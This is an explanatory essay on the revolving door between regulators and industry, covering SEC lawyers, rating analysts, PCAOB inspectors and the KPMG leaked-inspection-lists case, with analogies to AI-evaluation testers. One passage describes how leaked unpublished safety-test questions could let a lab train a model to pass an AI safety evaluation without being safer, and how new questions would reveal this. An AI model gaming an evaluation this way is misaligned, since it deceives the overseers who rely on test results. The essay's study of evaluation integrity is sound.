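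Member states wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy whose officials outlast every delegation and defend their own posts. Regular departures would also let in people with more recent technical knowledge and leave room for applicants from countries that had few staff at the start. A time limit may also protect independence, since an inspector who visits the same plants for twenty years can become too friendly with the people who run them. Independence seems to have been a lesser concern, because the limit also covers office staff who don't inspect.

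Under the seven-year limit, the average inspector would have about three and a half years in the job if inspectors arrived at a steady rate and all stayed the full term. Some would leave early, which lowers the average. New inspectors also need months of training, and some skills, such as noticing that a pipe leads to the wrong tank, take much longer to learn. Replacements also became harder to find, because countries that had given up their chemical weapons no longer trained people to handle them.

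The problem became urgent in 2013, when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons during a civil war and the OPCW had to send teams within days. Its governing council let it rehire, on short contracts, inspectors whose terms had recently ended. This solved the immediate shortage, but only because those inspectors were still available and willing to go. Nobody has published a measure of how far the tenure limit has led to missed findings or slower inspections.

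The limit also affects inspectors who still have years to serve. An inspector who joins at 35 knows she will need another job by 42. Her most likely employers are her own government, which the OPCW also inspects, and the chemical industry, whose plants she visits.

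## Financial regulators and the prospect of an industry job

The prospect of an industry job could make an overseer, such as a chemical weapons inspector, either more lenient or more thorough. Economists have theories for both effects and have tested them mostly on people who oversee finance, because court cases and credit ratings leave a public record of who decided what.

The rent-seeking hypothesis is that overseers who hope for industry jobs go easy on future employers. They might trade a favour for a job, or neglect their cases to build contacts they can lobby after they leave. The human-capital hypothesis is that such overseers work harder, because skill and toughness make them employable.

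*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) summarises two versions of the human-capital hypothesis, published separately by the economists Che and Salant in 1995. In Che's model, a regulator can spend her time acquiring technical expertise or connections, and she chooses whichever her future employers will pay for. If they pay for expertise, the agency has a better regulator until she leaves. Salant suggested that regulators may also enforce rules aggressively to show how able they are. Che modelled this case too, and found that the agency gains from letting people leave because everyone works harder to get noticed, even though it loses its ablest staff.

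### A model of one official's choice

Both hypotheses can be true of the same person. The following model is only an illustration and is much simpler than Che's or Salant's. Suppose an official chooses how tough to be, e, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

(d + h − r)e − ce²/2

Here d is her sense of duty, h is the job market's reward for the skill that tough work displays, and r is the reward for favours, which she gives up by being tough. The cost of effort is c. One more unit of toughness gains her d + h − r and costs her ce, so she stops where the two are equal:

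e* = (d + h − r)/c

| Situation | d | h | r | c | e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prospect of an outside job | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Employers pay mainly for skill | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Employers pay mainly for favours | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If the agency banned all outside jobs, h and r would both fall to zero and the official would choose a toughness of 3. The ban would therefore make her tougher if employers had been paying for favours, and softer if they had been paying for skill.

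In practice a favour usually goes to one company. Suppose h is 4 everywhere, but only one company has hinted at a job in return for favours, so r is 5 for that company and zero for the rest. The official's toughness is (6 + 4 − 5)/2, or 2.5, towards that company and (6 + 4)/2, or 5, towards every other. Her average record would look excellent, so a researcher who studied only averages would miss the favour to her future employer.

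The model treats toughness as always good, although a regulator can be too harsh. It also assumes that employers can see her work. If they can't, h will be small however skilled she is.

### Trial lawyers at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and many of its lawyers later join private firms that defend companies against it. In a 2015 journal article, deHaan and colleagues tracked 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil suits over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended in 2011, 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had left for other employers, and the rest were still at the SEC.

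The researchers judged toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the suit, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. They didn't count victories, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, which can be harsh or mild.

Lawyers who left for law firms of any kind had much the same record as everyone else, except that they won larger sums in cases where the SEC collected any money. The difference was clearer among those who joined specialist defence firms. The researchers measured specialisation by how many of the sample's cases a firm had defended. A rise of one case, roughly the step from the middle of the range to the top quarter, went with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The rent-seeking hypothesis predicts the opposite, because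 specialist firms benefit most from having a friend inside the SEC.

The evidence is weaker for two of the three signs. The result for chief executives falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for damages faded when the researchers ranked law firms by prestige instead. Talent may also explain the pattern, since the best lawyers may win tougher outcomes and attract better offers regardless of their career hopes. The researchers controlled for elite law schools and experience at the SEC, and argued that the distinction between talent and effort matters little for policy because the SEC got tougher results either way. But the distinction matters when considering a ban on such moves. If talent explains the whole difference, a ban wouldn't make the current lawyers more lenient, though it might put off talented applicants.

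deHaan and colleagues also found a few signs of favours. Among lawyers who went on to specialist firms, those at the Washington headquarters, where it is easiest to get to know senior officials, had fewer cases with criminal proceedings. Defence firms that employed more former SEC lawyers got their clients off with lower damages. In each comparison, the other signs of toughness showed no such weakness. In their last year at the SEC, departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive, but a lawyer who already has an offer no longer needs to impress anyone, so both hypotheses predict some slackening. The researchers made six comparisons of this kind, most of them with three outcomes each, and one or two could have come out this way by chance.

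The study also covers people who move in the other direction, as Irving and Leung did when they left AI labs for the UK institute. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, 141 involved a lawyer who had come to the SEC from a private law firm. These lawyers were not systematically tougher or softer than the others. However, they had worked for defence firms, not for the companies they were now suing, so their old loyalties may have been weaker than those of a tester who examines her former lab's models.

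### The cases nobody brought

deHaan and colleagues could study a case only once the SEC had filed suit. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could more safely let an investigation lapse, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated and left alone. The researchers tried to get round this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, in which the SEC had little choice but to sue. They reasoned that a lenient lawyer would then have to show it in the penalties. They found no such leniency, but the test is indirect.

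When the SEC drops an inquiry or decides not to investigate, for whatever reason, there is no court case for researchers to count, but some examples are known. *The Non-Revolving Door* (Platt, 2021) cites a newspaper report that a former SEC official was fined $50,000 for working for Robert Allen Stanford, who ran a huge Ponzi scheme, after taking part in SEC decisions not to investigate him. Chicago Booth Review, a business school's magazine, recalls that the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank in 2001 and that the SEC's enforcement director joined the bank a few months later, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

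Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, called the study interesting and creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". She examined how the researchers measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight. Both are hard to measure. A lawyer's eventual employer is a poor guide to what she hoped for, because some who stayed may have wanted to leave but received no offer. A large penalty may reflect the severity of the fraud more than the lawyer's determination. Hayes's verdict may still be too severe, because the study gives some reason to doubt that SEC lawyers were routinely lenient in the suits they filed.

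Trial lawyers may also be the wrong people to study. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, point out that SEC staff work in teams and that managers at several levels review their work, which leaves little room for a private favour. SEC division heads have more freedom, because they set priorities and can decide that a whole class of cases isn't worth bringing. The SEC nearly always promoted them from its own staff until the early 1980s, but since the late 1990s it has increasingly recruited them from private practice. At an AI institute, the director who decides which dangers to test for may likewise have more opportunity to help a lab than any tester does.

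### Bank regulators

Much bank supervision is confidential, so researchers can rarely tell what an individual examiner did. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) therefore compares staff movement with the number of severe penalties regulators imposed in each state and year. The career histories of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators came from CVs on a professional networking site.

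More staff left financial regulators for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and even more people joined. If staff were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues suggest that people go to work for regulators to learn complicated new rules and then sell that knowledge to banks, an idea they call "regulatory schooling". If so, officials have little reason to be lenient, but they may have a reason to favour complicated rules.

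A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that after a wave of bank failures, regulators become stricter and banks need more people who understand the rules, even if no official has planned her career around it. Statewide totals can also hide an examiner who was lenient with one bank. Chicago Booth Review's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) reports that the researchers called their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

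They had firmer evidence that regulators were finding it harder to keep people. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), the researchers' own summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that about 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest. The true fall may be somewhat smaller, because someone who spent a single year at a regulator in the late 1980s may have left it off a CV written decades later. Moves between regulators and the private sector were less than half as common as job changes within private finance. Still, a regulator that loses a third of its recruits within three years has to keep training new ones, and some of its former staff will end up working for the banks it examines.

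*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined executives' careers from 2001 to 2015 and found that financial firms became safer after hiring former regulators. In the quarter after the hire, swings in a firm's share price not explained by general market movements fell by about 7.5% of their average. Its debt also fell relative to its size. These effects were mostly stronger when the former regulator came from an agency that monitors banks' risks than from one that polices markets. Hiring executives without regulatory experience had no such effect.

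The people hired may have carried a norm of caution from government into industry. But, as with the college presidents, the decision to change may have come before the hire, and Shive and Forster think the regulator may sometimes have asked for the improvement. They found little sign of lighter penalties in the two years before or after a hire, but they could count only penalties that regulators had made public. They concluded only that any trading of favours was "not flagrant".

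### Rating analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so the agencies' analysts are more like auditors paid by AI labs than like civil servants. The agencies are also unusually easy to study, because their ratings are public and can be checked against later events.

In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, so that a real improvement in a company's finances wouldn't be mistaken for a favour. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but there was no evidence that they did the same for other companies they rated. The model produces almost exactly this pattern when only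 one company rewards favours.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019), a summary of a paper published the following year, reports evidence for both hypotheses in the same group of people. It covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. They rated securities that investment banks had assembled from loans. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings that had turned out wrong, so Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by the size of the corrections. She then compared it with the accuracy of colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time.

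About 27% of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above their colleagues' were 78% more likely to get such a job, an increase of 5.5 percentage points from a low starting chance.

Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder or whether banks were picking the most talented. She looked at how the same analysts performed as their chances of a bank job changed, for example when banks suddenly wanted more staff. She also used the departures of people who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. An analyst's accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation. This is some of the best evidence for the human-capital hypothesis, because an analyst's talent doesn't change when a bank starts hiring.

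Optimistic ratings did not raise an analyst's overall chance of a bank job, but optimism about one bank's deals did raise her chance of a job at that bank. In an earlier version of the paper, Kempf (2017) calculated that analysts were almost four times as likely to be heading for a bank whose products they weren't rating as for one whose products they were. Analysts therefore probably had a stronger incentive to be accurate than to flatter a bank.

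Many of these securities collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. Kempf compared analysts only with their own colleagues, so even the most accurate analyst at Moody's may have been too optimistic. Kempf concluded that job-hunting was unlikely to have been a major cause of the bad ratings, and pointed to other possible causes, such as the agencies' dependence on fees from the issuers.

An analyst who has no plans to leave may also have a reason to be lenient. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. The paper attributes this to Moody's weighing accuracy against the interests of its corporate clients. An evaluator that depends on fees from AI labs could put the same pressure on its testers, even if it banned them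 from ever working for a lab.

### Why the results differ from job to job

Kempf (2017) noticed that findings about the revolving door seem to depend on which decisions a researcher examines. Studies of everyone who leaves tend to find that the revolving door improves their work, while studies of how those people treated the firm that hired them tend to find favours.

| Study | People | Work examined | Result |
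|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC trial lawyers | Court cases, none of them defended by the lawyer's future employer | Tougher outcomes from those who joined specialist defence firms |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | Severe penalties by state and year | More departures when enforcement was strict |
| Kempf | Moody's analysts | Accuracy of all their ratings | Banks preferred accurate analysts |
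| Kempf | Moody's analysts | Ratings of one bank's deals | That bank was more likely to hire the optimists |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Rating analysts | Ratings of the future employer | Inflated before the move |

An official gains by doing her work well when many employers can see and check it. But she can gain more by favouring one company if she has discretion over something valuable to it and outsiders can't easily tell a favour from a judgement. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, went to prison for inflating the price of aircraft that the government planned to lease from Boeing, her future employer. Most favours are surely smaller and harder to prove. Patent examiners' decisions are public but involve a good deal of judgement, and Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

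More recent research gives the rent-seeking hypothesis some further support. Emery and Faccio (2025) review several such studies in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In one, Tenekedjieva found that American state insurance commissioners who moved to the industry had been lenient beforehand. In another, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that officials who later left for the private sector had issued fewer rules than officials who stayed, and that their rules cost less to comply with. This fits poorly with the regulatory schooling idea, which predicts that people who plan to leave will favour complicated rules.

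Emery and Faccio's own study is much broader than the others, covering the careers of 420,153 senior business people at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one person who had worked for a federal agency. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a government contract was 74% to 87% higher than well before the appointment. Appointing people who had left the agency longer ago made no difference.

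They take this as evidence that firms hire officials for their knowledge, but they define knowledge to include personal connections, which makes it broader than the technical skill in Che's model. These appointments also cost the government money. After appointing a former official, firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases they obtained were 24% larger. The effect was strongest in simple contracts, which should need the least renegotiation. Even if an official did nothing wrong in government, her next employer may use her experience at the public's expense.

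A tester at an AI institute is in some ways closer to the analysts Cornaggia and colleagues studied than to an SEC lawyer. Her work constantly requires judgement, such as how long to keep trying to break a safeguard and how bluntly to describe what she found. The public usually can't check these choices, but the lab often sees her results, so it can recognise and reward skill. Most of the Moody's analysts who moved to a bank went to one they had not recently dealt with. Few AI testers who want to join a leading lab will have that option, because there are only a few frontier labs and an experienced tester may have examined models from all of them. Jobs at universities, nonprofits and other governments reduce the temptation to go easy on a lab. Nobody has compared testers' reports on the labs they later joined with their reports on other labs, and doing so would require access to confidential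 results.

### Capture without a job offer

An official can also come to favour an industry without taking bribes or hoping for a job there. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that banks got their way before 2008 partly because regulators sincerely believed that loosening the rules was good for the public. Such cultural capture is possible because regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they consider part of their own group, people they look up to and people they know, according to a summary of Kwak's argument on the economics website ProMarket.

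In the model, cultural capture lowers d, an official's sense that toughness is her duty. Suppose she will never leave government, so h and r are both zero. If years of friendly meetings lower d from 6 to 4, her toughness falls from 3 to 2. She wouldn't feel less dutiful, because she would think a good regulator behaves this way. Banning her from industry jobs wouldn't make her tougher, since she would never have taken one.

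Kwak discusses a lawsuit that shows how hard this is to prove. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. This freed Citibank from California's law, and it won in the Supreme Court. The regulator may have been doing the bank a favour, or its staff may have absorbed the bankers' view of what makes a sensible rule, or they may just have read the statute that way. Economists could also argue in good faith that a single national rule would make credit cheaper.

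The larger argument about the crisis has the same problem. A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad when regulators made it. Two years after the chapter came out, Kwak wrote in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that he would "completely concede the identification problem". Regulators usually have several sufficient reasons for a decision, and nobody collects data on things like whose children go to school together.

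Platt offers some indirect evidence from a move that SEC lawyers don't make, to firms that sue companies on behalf of investors. The work is similar, pays well and serves much the same purpose as the SEC's. Yet none of the 2015 enforcement lawyers whom Platt traced had gone to such a firm, although many had joined the defence side. Of the enforcement division's managers in January 2020, 85% had worked for defence firms and none for investors' firms. Platt suggests that SEC lawyers may have adopted the defence bar's low opinion of investor lawsuits. But he says rent-seeking is also a possible explanation, since contacts inside the SEC are worth more to a firm whose clients the SEC is investigating.

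The most direct evidence comes from asking regulators. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, invited Columbia University finance professor David Beim to study the institution and the run-up to the financial crisis (CU Times, 2014). Beim's report, quoted in *Inside the New York Fed* (Muckraker Farm, 2014, reposted from ProPublica), said a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful in finding problems and following them up.

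Interviews after a disaster are imperfect evidence, because people know by then what they should have noticed. The report also described examiners who were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their superiors, and that fear could make them defer to bankers without being fond of them. But one supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." A database of careers would record his new job but not the capture he described.

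## Audit inspectors who join the firms they inspected

Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, but the body that inspects American audit firms must publish some of its own. Researchers can therefore check whether a firm's inspection results improve after it hires former inspectors.

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The company pays the firm, and a committee of the company's directors can dismiss it, so a strict auditor risks losing a client. In 2002, after several accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

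The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year. It selects some of their audits using confidential criteria, then reads the workpapers, where auditors record what they checked. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, explains that a serious deficiency in an inspection report means the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be right.

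### Hiring after a bad report

Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, studied whether large audit firms hire former PCAOB staff in response to bad reports, and what happens afterwards. The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to identify 104 people who had worked on inspections at the PCAOB and then taken senior jobs at one of the 11 largest firms, and compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes an earlier version of the study.

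Firms hired more former inspectors after bad reports. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, instead of about nine, hired roughly one more former inspector over the next 18 months, which doubled the usual number. An inspector who writes a harsh report thus increases the demand for inspectors like herself, as the human-capital hypothesis would suggest.

Firms that hired more former inspectors had fewer deficiencies in the year after the hire, but not in the same year. This delay looks more like the result of learning than of influence. If a former inspector knows which audits her old colleagues are about to inspect, or can persuade them to be lenient, her new firm should benefit at once, and her information will then go out of date. If she teaches the firm to do better audits, she first has to train people and change how they work, so inspectors won't see the results until the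 following year.

The researchers also looked at people who joined audit firms from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules. These people know accounting very well but don't know how the PCAOB inspects. Firms didn't hire more of them after bad reports, and hiring them wasn't linked to better results. This suggests that former inspectors bring firms something specific to their PCAOB experience. However, the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. A firm that has had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway, and it may also be retraining its staff. Because firms didn't tend to hire the accounting experts after bad years, the comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of hiring inspectors.

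The published study also found no significant link between the number of former inspectors a firm hired and the quality of its audits. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that former inspectors know how to perform and document an audit to satisfy PCAOB reviewers, which doesn't necessarily make clients' accounts more accurate.

*Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. Clients of firms with former PCAOB staff had fewer restatements, which are corrections to published accounts and often mean that the auditor missed something important. Among clients at high risk of misstating their accounts, the firms' opinions on internal controls were also more accurate, and the clients reported lower discretionary accruals. An accrual is income or a cost that a company records before cash changes hands,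 such as a December sale paid for in March. Discretionary accruals depend on managers' judgement, so managers can use them to make profits look better.

Maex and his co-authors also interviewed practitioners, who said, according to George Mason University, that PCAOB staff see many firms' methods and learn which ones work, whereas a partner who has spent a career at one firm may know only that firm's methods and a handful of clients. A tester at an AI institute who has examined models from several labs may have the same advantage over someone who has worked at only one lab.

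The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Audit quality has no single measure, and a benefit limited mainly to risky clients could disappear in an average across all clients. But Krishnan and colleagues describe their results as only "some evidence", and firms chose whom to hire in both studies. The evidence that former inspectors improve inspection results is stronger than the evidence that they improve audits.

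### KPMG and the stolen lists

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how senior staff at KPMG, one of the "Big Four" audit firms, used former inspectors to cheat. In 2013, inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better inspection results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm.

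Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits the regulator planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. On Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality there, asked him over lunch whether a particular bank was on the list. By Sweet's account, Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet handed over the list of banks within days.

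KPMG had already locked nearly all the files for that year's audits, so it was too late to change them. Sweet instead told some partners why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, which helped them prepare answers for the inspectors. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's choices.

Meanwhile, Sweet was urging KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB. Before KPMG made her an offer, she sent him a confidential document and told him about a cancelled inspection. She joined the firm in August 2015.

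KPMG's next source was Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspections leader, who never worked for KPMG. He was angry about missing a promotion in March 2016, and later that month he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients' accounts, but auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to put their files in order. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide why they were doing this, a partner told colleagues that it was routine work covering 35 banks.

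That year the inspectors made no comments on KPMG's audits of banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area they had often criticised before. They marked two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as examples of unusually good work. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in that area in six. The sample is small and those banks may have been harder to audit, but the comparison suggests that much of the improvement existed only in files KPMG knew the inspectors would read.

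In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 audits, most or all of them still under way. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". But a partner whom Sweet had warned about an inspection became suspicious. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. Her suspicion, rather than detection by the PCAOB, ended the scheme.

The KPMG case also weakens the argument from delay. The firm's results improved in 2016, the year after Sweet and Holder arrived, so a researcher looking only at timing would have mistaken the fraud for learning. Sweet's list was out of date by then, but Holder got a new one through a friendship with Wada. There is no sign that the other ten large firms were getting such lists, so learning may still explain most of the general pattern.

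### The penalty and the prosecutions

In June 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Auditors had sent each other the answers, including those for training the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit. Some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right.

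In the criminal cases, Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty, while Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted both men of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both remained free on bail while they appealed.

Wire fraud involves taking money or property. In December 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in a separate case that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In July 2023, prosecutors conceded in a *Motion Information Statement* to the same court that they hadn't shown the inspection lists to be any different. The lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The court sent the case back for dismissal in December 2023, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

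By March 2024 the trial court had also thrown out the convictions of the four who pleaded guilty. Holder had already served her eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Nobody now has a criminal conviction for the leaks, but the courts did not find that the leaks never happened. By the same reasoning, an American government institute's unpublished test questions might not count as property either, though leaking them could still break other laws or a contract.

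### Learning the standard and learning the test

Former inspectors can teach an audit firm to audit better, which also improves its inspection results, or teach it what inspectors look for, which improves only the results. Much of what they know falls between the two. For example, a clearer file makes an audit easier for inspectors to approve. Writing it may also lead an auditor to notice a gap in the evidence, or it may just take up her time.

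Someone who leaves an AI institute or an evaluator for a lab would have similar kinds of knowledge.

| What the new employee knows | In auditing | In AI testing | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | How to check whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans | How to find requests that get past a model's safeguards | Better work and better results |
| The examiner's habits | What inspectors expect to see in a file | How an institute grades a doubtful answer | Better results, and perhaps better work |
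| The exam itself | Which audits inspectors will read | The unpublished test questions | Better results, with little or no better work |

Suppose an institute has 200 unpublished requests for help with dangerous biology, and a lab's model refuses 140 of them, or 70%. One of the institute's testers then joins the lab and shares the requests with her new colleagues, who train the model to refuse them. At the next test it refuses 198, or 99%, and the institute could reasonably conclude that the safeguards had become much stronger. The institute could check this by writing 100 new requests, much as the PCAOB used its ten replacement banks. If the model refused only 72 of the new requests, the institute would know that nearly all the improvement came from learning the test.

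Leaked test questions could make an AI model a little safer, because a model trained to refuse 200 requests may also refuse others like them, whereas tidying one bank's file does not improve another bank's audit. But a tester's knowledge could stay useful to a lab for years, because good questions are hard to write and an institute may reuse them for much longer than the PCAOB, which draws up a new list each year, keeps its own. A lab that runs the model on its own servers during a test may also be able to read the questions without hiring anyone, unless its agreement with the institute prevents this.

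Sweet must have known he was wrong to copy files, but an AI tester who moves from an institute to a lab could pass on part of a test without meaning to. If her new manager asks which risks need more work, she will probably think first of those she used to test for. Her advice may be good, since the institute presumably chose those risks because they are serious, but the lab might then neglect dangers that the institute doesn't test for.

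### The inspection results of 2025

Inspection results can also improve because inspectors become more lenient. In August 2026 the PCAOB published its reports on the 2025 inspections of the largest firms. Kramer calculates that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

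Kramer puts the odds that chance caused the fall in the overall rate from 2024 to 2025 at one in 14,000. The PCAOB may instead have changed how it picks audits, or the firms may have improved. The rate had already fallen in 2024, but if the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%, or 14% if the trend is measured only from 2023. The PCAOB published a staff study of the 2024 improvement but did not explain the larger one in 2025.

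Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC, which oversees it, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had all worked at Ernst & Young, and the chief accountant can rule on a firm's challenge to a finding. The report on Ernst & Young was dated two months later than those on KPMG and Deloitte, which might mean that the firm had challenged the draft. Kramer doesn't know whether the three officials recused themselves, and accepts that any explanation is speculative. He spent 12 years at the PCAOB, which may incline him to trust its inspectors more than its new leaders.

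In 2019 the watchdog group POGO found that a large percentage of PCAOB employees had already worked at a Big Four firm, so the inspectors' shared background can't explain a sudden fall in 2025, although a change in leadership might. Restatements would be a better check because they don't depend on how strict the PCAOB is, but companies can take years to discover that their accounts were wrong.

### Auditors who join their clients

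Some auditors leave to work for a company that their old firm still audits. Their former colleagues may find it awkward to challenge them, and the auditors who left know how those colleagues check accounts.

The energy company Enron is the best-known example. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron since it was formed in 1985, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, and former Andersen auditors held important finance jobs at Enron when it collapsed in December 2001. Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients and paid it large fees for both consulting and auditing. Fear of losing that income could explain Andersen's leniency just as well as friendship with former colleagues could.

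In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, also warned Andersen about possible problems with Enron's accounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. An Andersen employee called an emergency meeting, where those present agreed to consult the firm's legal adviser. Andersen said it also told Enron's general counsel and learned that a law firm was already investigating. That law firm called the accounting "creative and aggressive" but not technically inappropriate. The auditors heard about the problem more than three months before the collapse, but nobody with enough authority acted in time.

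Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, examined companies' accounts for 1998 and 1999. They used a statistical model to predict each company's accruals and called the difference between the predicted and reported figures abnormal. If the model predicts $10 million and a company reports $14 million, the abnormal part is $4 million. Companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than other companies, even those with similar performance. An unusually large number of them also just met analysts' profit forecasts, and unusually few just missed. This is what one would expect if managers were adjusting profits to reach a target and the auditors were letting them.

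Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, studied executives who had worked for their company's audit firm. In 71.3% of cases, the tie arose because an auditor had gone to work for a client. In the rest, the company had hired the executive's former firm. Companies with either kind of tie were significantly more likely to get a clean audit opinion, meaning one without reservations. A promised job can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appeared where the executive had joined the company before it hired the audit firm. Familiarity between the executive and the auditors might explain it, or companies run by former auditors may keep better accounts.

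Other studies found little harm. Geiger, Lennox and North (2007) found in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms* that only 6.1% of the finance and accounting officers in their sample came straight from the company's auditor between 1985 and 2002. Investors reacted better to these appointments than to others, especially at smaller companies, and the companies' reporting didn't get worse.

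*The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) also found little support for fears that such hiring seriously damages auditors' independence. Yet when Geiger sent the SEC an earlier draft, he wrote that the findings supported limits on such hiring (Geiger, 2002). The draft's conclusion was based on the absolute size of accruals and the published paper's on changes in their level, so the answer seems to depend heavily on the measure. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door*, a review of 47 studies, calls the evidence inconclusive.

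The former auditor's new job may matter more than the move itself. Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, studied former partners who sat on the committee that oversees a company's audit. Their sample contained 4,906 companies over nine years, according to UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*. Companies whose committee included a former partner of their audit firm were 21% less likely to misstate their results and paid about 3% less for their audits. But they were also less likely to dismiss that firm, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to the former partner's lasting identification with it.

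A finance chief prepares the accounts and looks good when profits are high, whereas a committee member's job is to make sure the accounts are right. That could explain why Menon and Williams found signs of harm and Christensen and colleagues found a benefit. The studies also cover different periods, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had imposed a waiting period on such moves by the time the later study began. Companies that choose a former auditor for the committee may also already be more careful, although the researchers tried to adjust for this.

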